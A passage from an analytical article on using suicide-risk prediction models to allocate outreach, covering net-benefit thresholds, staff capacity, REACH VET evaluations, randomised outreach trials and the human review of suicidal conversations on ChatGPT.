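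The implied threshold also shows whether the list is too short. In the primary care simulation, follow-up calls were worth their cost at a yearly risk of 0.78%. Specialist visits ranked between the 90th and 95th percentiles had a risk of 1.96% in 90 days. On those figures, calling one more of these patients would bring a net gain of about $260, so staffing sets the top 5% limit and the health system has a case for hiring. The gain could be smaller because patients who already see a specialist may benefit less from a call.

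Adding staff would also help more than improving the algorithm. When each model flagged the top 1% of specialist visits, the simplest caught 16.0% of the visits that were followed by an attempt and the most complex caught 18.2%. Flagging the top 5% with the simplest model would catch about 42%.

A capacity rule has the advantage of needing only a good ranking. The simplest model predicted an average risk of 14.9% for the top 1% of specialist visits, compared with 10.4% observed, but that error does not change who is on the list. However, staff can't determine from the ranking alone when to stop. If the invented health system could make 8,000 calls at a threshold of 0.3%, the last 3,000 would go to people with a risk of about 0.16% and would lower the net benefit by 4.3. Staff should call in order of risk until they reach the threshold or run out of time.

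*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a paper on palliative care, bases its cutoff on capacity, using the share of patients for whom the hospital wants alerts. It estimates the value of outcomes separately. It also assumes that clinicians may offer the same care to patients without an alert, so it counts only the benefit the model adds to their ordinary judgement.

### Many patients briefly, or a few for longer

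Case management after psychiatric discharge involves frequent appointments, following up with patients who miss them and support in the community. Kessler and colleagues note that there are too few specially trained staff to provide this at nearly 100 VA inpatient units and more than 1,000 outpatient clinics. They were piloting a telephone programme run by a central team, which would need fewer trained staff.

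A programme with a fixed number of staff has to choose how many patients to take on and how long to keep them. Kessler and colleagues compare plans of different lengths by their PPV per 100 patient-years, which here amounts to the PPV per year of case management.

All four simple plans in the next table use 60 patient-months per 100 discharges. The third column shows the number of suicides in the test data that happened while the patient would have been in the programme. These numbers are calculated from the model's published sensitivities. The last two rows are not part of the paper's comparison and have been added here.

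| Plan | Patient-months per 100 discharges | Suicides during the programme | PPV per year of case management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60% for 1 month | 60 | 58 | 1.0% |
| Top 20% for 3 months | 60 | 75 | 1.3% |
| Top 10% for 6 months | 60 | 84 | 1.4% |
| Top 5% for 12 months | 60 | 74 | 1.2% |
| Graded plan (see below) | 57 | 94 | 1.7% |

Kessler and colleagues compare the first three plans and conclude that staff would save more lives by working longer with fewer patients, if the plans were equally effective. But the fourth plan, keeping the top 5% for a full year, does worse than keeping the top 10% for six months, because the risk falls over time and many of the suicides are among patients ranked just below the top 5%.

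Varying the length of support by risk works better. The graded plan supports the 5% of people at highest risk for six months, the next 5% for three months and the next 50% for one week. It covers ten more suicides than the best simple plan and uses slightly less staff time. That advantage is probably overstated, because the combination was chosen by looking at the results, and only 29 suicides in the test data happened in the first week.

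Equal effectiveness is a strong assumption too. Each new patient takes time to assess and get to know, so the one-week and one-month plans take more staff time than their patient-months suggest. But a short programme could keep protecting people after it ends, and the table doesn't count that benefit.

### Cheap contact for many, intensive help for a few

A health system can also vary the kind of help. In the primary care simulation, flagging one person cost about $171 for calls and $1,054 for therapy, and therapy cut the risk of an attempt by much more. Add a letter, with invented figures of $1 and a 1% reduction in risk. With an avoided attempt valued at $130,000, the tiers would be:

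| Predicted yearly risk | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.08% | Nothing extra |
| 0.08% to 0.82% | Letter |
| 0.82% to 2.2% | Calls |
| Above 2.2% | Therapy |

Each cutoff compares an option with the next cheaper one. Therapy was worth its cost compared with no outreach at a risk of 1.7%, but calls are better value for a person at 1.9%, because the further reduction in risk from therapy is too small to justify the extra $883. The cutoff for choosing therapy over calls is 2.2%, which is $883 divided by the extra benefit per unit of risk (about $39,900).

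In the invented population, the 1,000 people at 3% would get therapy and everyone else would get a letter. If therapists could see only 300 of the 1,000, the other 700 should get calls. The net gain, excluding the letters, would then be about $582,000, compared with $241,000 if those 700 went on a waiting list and $488,000 if all 1,000 got calls. A service short of therapists therefore loses much less if it can offer a cheaper option.

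The harm of a contact should include the loss of other work staff could have done in that time. If a flagged patient gets an appointment that would otherwise have gone to someone else, that other patient bears part of the harm. Net benefit leaves this out unless the threshold reflects it.

### Repeated flags and alert fatigue

Shortreed and colleagues' data for predicting attempts included 15.2 million specialist visits by 1.5 million people, about ten per person. A model that scores visits can therefore flag the same person many times.

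Counting flagged visits instead of people can make outreach look much more efficient than it is. Suppose a model flags 1,000 visits by 200 people, five visits each within the same few weeks, and 10 of these people later attempt suicide. The PPV is 5% either way. At a threshold of 2%, counting visits gives 50 true positives, 950 false positives and a net benefit of +30.6 cases. But if staff make contact at every visit and only the first contact helps, just 10 of the 1,000 contacts count as true positives, and the net benefit is −10.2. Contacting each person once gives +6.1.

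*Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which, each day, a provider picks the two patients with the highest predicted risk of returning to the emergency department, and no patient can be picked twice. The simulation accounts for limited staff time and repeated flags, and it estimates the number of return visits prevented and the money saved after paying the provider. For suicide risk, permanently excluding patients would be dangerous, since a person may be in much greater danger six months later. A service could instead suppress repeat flags for a set period unless the score rises sharply.

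If alert fatigue leads clinicians to ignore some flags at random, the effect is the same as picking names at random from the list. If clinicians act on 90% of flags from a list of 1,000 people, the net benefit at a threshold of 0.3% is 24.4 (90% of 27.1). A list of 5,000 would have a net benefit of 35.1 if they acted on every flag, but it does worse than the shorter list if they act on fewer than about 69%. A health system could measure the response rate before and after lengthening a list, and shorten it again if the rate drops too far.

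### Suicidal conversations on ChatGPT

Human review is hardest to scale for a chatbot's user base. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

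Detecting these conversations differs from predicting an attempt because the event is already in the text, but the arithmetic of rare events is the same. The next table assumes that a detector finds 90% of the 1.2 million users, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged user, and each reviewer can do this for 30 hours a week. The 90%, ten-minute and 30-hour figures are invented.

| Specificity | Correct flags per week | False flags per week | PPV | Reviewers needed |
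|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% | 50,400 |
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | 57% | 10,400 |
| 99.99% | 1.08 million | 0.08 million | 93% | 6,400 |

Better specificity cuts the work by a factor of eight, but there are so many real cases that even a detector with almost no false positives would need thousands of reviewers. A team of 500 could review 90,000 users a week, fewer than one in thirteen of the 1.2 million, so it would have to start with the most urgent conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

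The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% would flag about 0.1% of users by mistake, which is two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector, but says that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

Automated responses aren't limited by staff capacity. OpenAI trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines, and an unneeded helpline number does a user very little harm, so the threshold for showing one can be very low. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI added an optional feature in May 2026 to connect users with someone they trust. Alerting another person based only on the detector's output would need a much higher threshold. At a specificity of 99%, 88 of every 100 alerts would be about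 someone who had shown no explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent.

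## Whether contacting the people flagged helps them

Net benefit assigns the same value to every case reached, which assumes that contact helps all future cases equally. A validation study can't test this assumption, because it records who has the event but not what contact would have changed.

Suppose half of the 1,000 people at 3% risk in the invented population have no regular care, and calls cut their risk of an attempt by 17%. The other half already see a specialist every week, and calls cut their risk by only 2%. At the primary care simulation's figures of $171 per person called and $130,000 per attempt avoided, calling all 1,000 brings a net gain of about $198,000, not the $488,000 calculated earlier. Calling only the people without regular care would bring $244,000. Everyone in the example has the same risk, so even a perfect risk model could not distinguish the two groups.

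### Predicting benefit instead of risk

The benefit of contacting a person is a difference between two risks:

benefit = risk without contact − risk with contact

A risk model estimates only a person's risk without contact. Kessler and colleagues' second kind of model, a model of individual treatment effects, estimates how much contact would change that risk. The two models rank people in the same order if contact lowers everyone's risk by the same fraction, r. If r varies, the threshold c/(rL) differs from person to person, and no single cutoff on predicted risk is right for everyone.

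Treatment effect models need different data from risk models. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a call, so researchers must compare similar people who were and were not contacted. Random assignment is the safest way to make that comparison fair.

Comparing the effect of outreach between groups also takes far more data than measuring its average effect. Suppose a trial is just large enough to detect the average effect. If its participants are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people. For rare events, even the average effect is hard to detect, as the VA's experience with REACH VET illustrates.

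### Who is on the REACH VET list

The VA draws up a separate REACH VET list for each facility, and clinicians contact the flagged patients without a script. According to Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, clinicians tell veterans that they have been identified as at elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), some coordinators said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

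Contacting the list has a higher net benefit than contacting everyone or no one when the threshold is between the event rate among people not on the list and the event rate among those on it. The 2018 counts from Harris and colleagues are enough to calculate this range, but the study does not include the calculation.

| Event within 30 days | Rate among the 6,276 flagged | Rate among everyone else | Unnecessary contacts worth one case |
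|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 0.054% | 0.0028% | 1,850 to 36,000 |
| Attempt or death | 5.2% | 0.030% | 18 to 3,300 |

For deaths, using the list has a higher net benefit than contacting everyone or no one at thresholds from about 0.003% to 0.054%. For attempts and deaths combined, it does so from 0.03% to 5.2%. A clinician who would make 100 unnecessary contacts to reach one case has a threshold of about 1%, and should therefore use the list if the aim is to prevent attempts, but not if the aim is to prevent only deaths within 30 days.

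Thirty days is too short to judge outreach, because a safety plan may protect someone for longer. In the VA's evaluation, described below, 0.28% of flagged patients died by suicide within six months. In the primary care simulation, follow-up calls were worth their cost once the yearly risk of suicide reached 0.07%. The threshold for attempts was 0.78% a year, and 5.2% of flagged patients attempted suicide in one month. The VA's outreach may cost more than those calls, but these risks are far enough above the thresholds to justify a much higher cost. If contact works as well for these veterans as it did in the trials behind the simulation, the VA is right to contact them.

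REACH VET could have only a small effect on the total number of suicides. In an average month, 3.4 of the VA's 179 suicides were among people on its list. Preventing all of them would cut the total by 1.9%, and preventing 17% of them would cut it by 0.3%, although protection lasting beyond 30 days would add to that. The overall veteran suicide rate is therefore a poor measure of REACH VET's effect. Officials told Congress in 2025 that the number of veteran suicides had hardly changed since 2008, but about half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had not used the VA's health or benefits services.

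### What the outreach changed

Evaluating REACH VET is difficult because patients often enter the list just after a crisis. Many would have fewer attempts over the next six months even if nobody called. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by using three comparisons at once, a design known as triple differences. They compared:

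- the six months after a patient entered the list with the six months before;
- patients in the top 0.1% with those in the next 0.2%, whom the programme did not contact;
- patients from 2017 and 2018 with patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme began.

The table shows the change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, in percentage points.

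| Risk group | During the programme | Before the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | −10 | −7 |
| Next 0.2% | −4 | −3 |
| Difference | −6 | −4 |

Attempts fell in every group. Under this design, the estimated effect of REACH VET is the difference between −6 and −4, a reduction of 2 percentage points. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated a reduction of 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). They describe this as a "5% reduction in the probability" of a documented attempt, and later papers repeat the phrase, but it is an absolute difference rather than a relative one.

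It is odd that adjusting for age and sex raises the estimate from 2 to 5 points. Both are the same before and after a patient is flagged, so adjusting for them should hardly affect a before-and-after comparison. The larger figure probably comes from how the statistical model converts its results into percentage points, so 2 points is the safer estimate.

The programme also seems to have improved care. Over six months, flagged patients completed an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments and had 0.08 fewer psychiatric admissions. Among patients without a recent safety plan, the share who received one rose by about 4 percentage points, or 8 after adjustment. These results came while the programme was still being established. In December 2018, staff tried to reach 86% of the flagged patients and succeeded with 71% of those, or about 61% of the whole list. By September 2021, according to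 McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, they tried to reach 99% and succeeded with 89% of those.

This is decent evidence of benefit, but it is not a randomised trial. McCarthy and colleagues found that the groups' attempt rates were already following slightly different trends before patients were flagged, even in the triple comparison. But clinicians who pay more attention to a patient are more likely to hear about and record an attempt, which would hide some of the benefit.

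With a reduction of 2 percentage points, the VA has to flag about 50 people to prevent one from having a documented attempt. At $130,000 per attempt avoided, outreach would be worth up to $2,600 per person flagged. But the $130,000 includes the chance that an attempt is fatal, and the evaluation did not find fewer deaths.

### Deaths by suicide

Of the 30,288 flagged patients whose causes of death were available, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months. Before the programme, the rate in the top 0.1% of patients by risk was 0.25%. In the next 0.2%, the rate went from 0.18% to 0.16%. These differences were well within what chance could produce. Chance could also hide a 17% cut, or about 14 deaths, because it can easily move a count of 84 by 18 in either direction.

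Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the study to 266,246 observations and up to 24 months of follow-up. Over 24 months, the suicide rate in the top 0.1% was 1.58 times the rate in the next 0.2% before the programme and 1.46 times the rate during it (both hazard ratios). The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24, so the programme's true effect could be anything from a suicide rate about a third lower to one about a quarter higher.

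The twelve-month result is less encouraging, with a ratio of 1.25 (interval 0.94 to 1.67). If the design is sound, the interval rules out a reduction of more than about 6% in the first year. But Dent and colleagues warn that they may not have fully accounted for differences between the groups that changed over time, and the 24-month estimate is in the opposite direction.

By one calculation, a study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide over twelve months. REACH VET had flagged about 130,000 veterans by late 2025, so the VA can't settle the question by waiting a few more years. Finding out whether the programme helps one half of its patients 10 points more than the other half would take more than 5 million patients.

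David Shulkin, who ran the VA when the programme started, told Government Executive that later research had shown it was saving veterans' lives. Neither evaluation found that it saved lives, but they don't rule it out.

Dent and colleagues suggest one reason outreach might prevent attempts but not deaths. People who die by suicide tend to be older than those who survive an attempt, more often male, and more likely to use a highly lethal method. Outreach may work less well for them. If so, treatment effects are unequal, which is a problem for REACH VET because its model was built to find the people most likely to die.

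### Measuring accuracy while the programme is running

Once staff act on a model's predictions, the predictions change the outcomes used to judge them. Let r be the relative reduction in risk, averaged over everyone flagged, including those whom staff never reach. Then:

measured PPV = PPV without the programme × (1 − r)

The more events outreach prevents among the people flagged, the lower the model's measured PPV and net benefit. If it prevented every event, the measured PPV would be zero, and a decision curve would show the model doing worse than contacting no one.

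Harris and colleagues thought the programme had little effect on their 2018 figures because it reduced attempts by only 5%. If that figure is in percentage points, the distortion could be larger. Suppose that 15% of flagged patients would have had a documented attempt within six months without the programme. A reduction of 2 points would then be a relative cut of 13%, and the PPV for attempts and deaths without the programme would be about 6.0% instead of the measured 5.2%. A reduction of 5 points would be a relative cut of 33%, and the PPV would be about 7.8%.

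Closer monitoring has the opposite effect, making the measured PPV too high if clinicians record attempts among flagged patients that they would otherwise have missed. Nobody knows which bias is larger, but neither is likely to change the conclusion about a list whose PPV is so far above the threshold for calls.

The programme probably didn't distort the figures for deaths much, because neither evaluation found that it affected deaths. In the original test of the model, the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at 30 times the average rate. In 2018, the top 0.1% died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of other patients. The interval around the later figure runs from 12 to 31, so the drop could be due to chance or to the model becoming less accurate as it aged.

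A health system can avoid the problem by running the model silently before launch, as Vanderbilt did, or by leaving a random sample of flagged patients to usual care. Withholding calls from high-risk patients is ethically uncomfortable, but it is easier to defend when staff can't call everyone, because drawing lots is then one way to allocate the calls.

REACH VET 2.0, the updated model in use since June 2025, has some of the same problem. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the model was developed with 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, and that it identifies cases better than the old model. The original programme was contacting patients for most of those years, so outreach may already have lowered the risk of some people in the new model's training data.

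Kessler told Government Executive that applying another model to recently hospitalised patients would find three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same effort. Finding more of them would save more lives only if contacting them prevents deaths.

### A trial of outreach to 18,882 patients

The largest randomised test of outreach to people flagged for suicide risk did not use a risk model. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, recruited outpatients at four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 18,882 of them to one of three groups:

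- Care management, in which staff regularly assessed patients' risk, mostly through online messages, and helped them get follow-up care.
- Skills training, an online course in four techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as mindfulness and paced breathing, with messages from a coach.
- Usual care, with no extra contact.

Both programmes lasted up to a year and supplemented patients' ordinary treatment. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describes how the system assigned patients automatically, before anyone asked whether they wanted to take part. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a programme, which a health system needs to know when deciding whom to contact.

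| Group | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3.1% | – |
| Care management | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Neither programme reduced self-harm, and patients offered skills training harmed themselves more often. If that difference was real, the offer led to about eight more people per 1,000 harming themselves. The evidence of harm is not strong, because the confidence interval nearly includes 1. The results for severe self-harm and for a broader definition were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Still, the trial makes a substantial benefit from the skills training very unlikely.

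Only 31% of patients offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training actively took part. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that patients who started a programme and left within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, while those who declined outright had the lowest. Patients chose whether to take part and whether to stay, and those in most distress may have been the least able to continue, so this doesn't show that dropping out is dangerous or that declining is safe. Simon concluded that staff should stop contacting a patient who finds it unhelpful.

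Psychiatric News (2022) quotes Simon and colleagues as writing that their findings do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk. They blamed the low-intensity versions of the two programmes. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that all the patients already had access to specialist mental health care, so the results might differ for people without it. Both points are fair, and the follow-up calls in the primary care simulation involved more personal contact than these messages. But health systems are most likely to offer cheap, low-intensity contact to a long list of flagged people.

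### What a null or harmful effect does to the verdict

Without outreach, the patients in the trial had a 3.1% risk of self-harm over 18 months, or about 2% a year, well above the 0.78% threshold for follow-up calls. The calculated net benefit of contacting all of them would therefore have been positive at that threshold. The trial found no gain because the assumed effect of contact was wrong, not because the patients were poorly chosen.

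The next table shows how the verdict on the invented model changes with the effect of a call, using the same cost and value per attempt as before. The last column gives the result if the health system calls the 1,000 people at 3% risk regardless.

| Effect of calls on attempts | Threshold | Best policy | Net gain from calling the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% fewer | 0.78% | Call the top 1,000 | +$488,000 |
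| 5% fewer | 2.6% | Call the top 1,000 | +$24,000 |
| 3% fewer | 4.4% | Call no one | −$54,000 |
| No effect | None | Call no one | −$171,000 |
| 7% more | None | Call no one | −$444,000 |

The last row uses the trial's central estimate for care management. The decision curve is the same in every row, so an analyst who assumes a 17% effect will calculate a net benefit of +22.4 per 100,000 whatever effect the calls actually have.

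A more accurate model increases an intervention's total effect, whether that effect is helpful or harmful. If an intervention raised everyone's risk by 29%, the estimated increase for skills training, offering it to the 1,000 people the model ranks highest would cause about nine extra attempts. Offering it to 1,000 people chosen at random would cause fewer than one.

Low PPV is therefore not to blame for results like these, although critics often treat it as the main problem with risk models. The trial also can't support the use of risk models, because its patients were selected with a questionnaire, and people flagged by a model might respond better or worse to contact.

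### Trials that use a risk model

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of what clinicians do when the Vanderbilt model flags a patient. The trial ran in neurology clinics that did not routinely screen for suicide risk. The model flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) where the predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. For a random half of the flagged visits, an alert popped up on the clinician's screen. For the rest, the elevated risk score appeared only in the patient's summary panel.

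Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits with a pop-up alert and 4% of visits with a quieter display. They documented an assessment at 22% and 4% of these visits, respectively, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. If clinicians ignored alerts at random, the hospital would keep 42% of the model's net benefit with pop-ups and 4% with the quieter display. Pop-ups also cause alert fatigue, which a six-month trial with a few hundred alerts can't measure well.

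The trial could not show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, because it was too small and both groups received some form of alert. No patient had a recorded attempt or recorded suicidal thoughts within 30 days of a flagged visit.

The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, so if the predictions had been right, about 20 of the 596 flagged visits would have been followed by an attempt, but none was recorded. Assessments can't explain the gap, because clinicians made one at fewer than a quarter of the flagged visits. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the more likely explanation is the miscalibration seen in the model's earlier test, where visits above the same 2% cutoff had an actual risk of about 0.4%. At that rate, two or three attempts would be expected in the trial, and seeing none would not be surprising. A cutoff of 0.4% may still be reasonable for asking a patient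 a few questions, but it is a different policy from the stated 2% cutoff.

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial that tests the effect on attempts directly, in the behavioural health clinics of Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the new approach at a randomly chosen time, so researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those that have not, and each clinic with its own past. The registry record reproduced by Tundra Space lists an enrolment of 394,000 people and a completion date of January 2026.

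In this trial, a flag prompts the clinician to carry out a full suicide risk assessment even if the patient skipped the routine questionnaire or denied having suicidal thoughts. The clinician and the patient then decide what to do next. The flags could reach people whom questionnaires miss. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in VA data occurred among patients who had screened negative on the questionnaire's item about suicidal thoughts.

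The trial's main outcome is the rate of suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The three health systems already offer safety planning and other suicide prevention care, so the trial measures what a model adds to a fairly strong service. A null result could mean that the model flagged people clinicians already knew were at risk, that clinicians did not act on the flags, or that the care did not work. Stumbo and colleagues plan to record how many patients the model identifies beyond the questionnaire, how many receive an assessment, and how soon they get further care, which should help distinguish these explanations.
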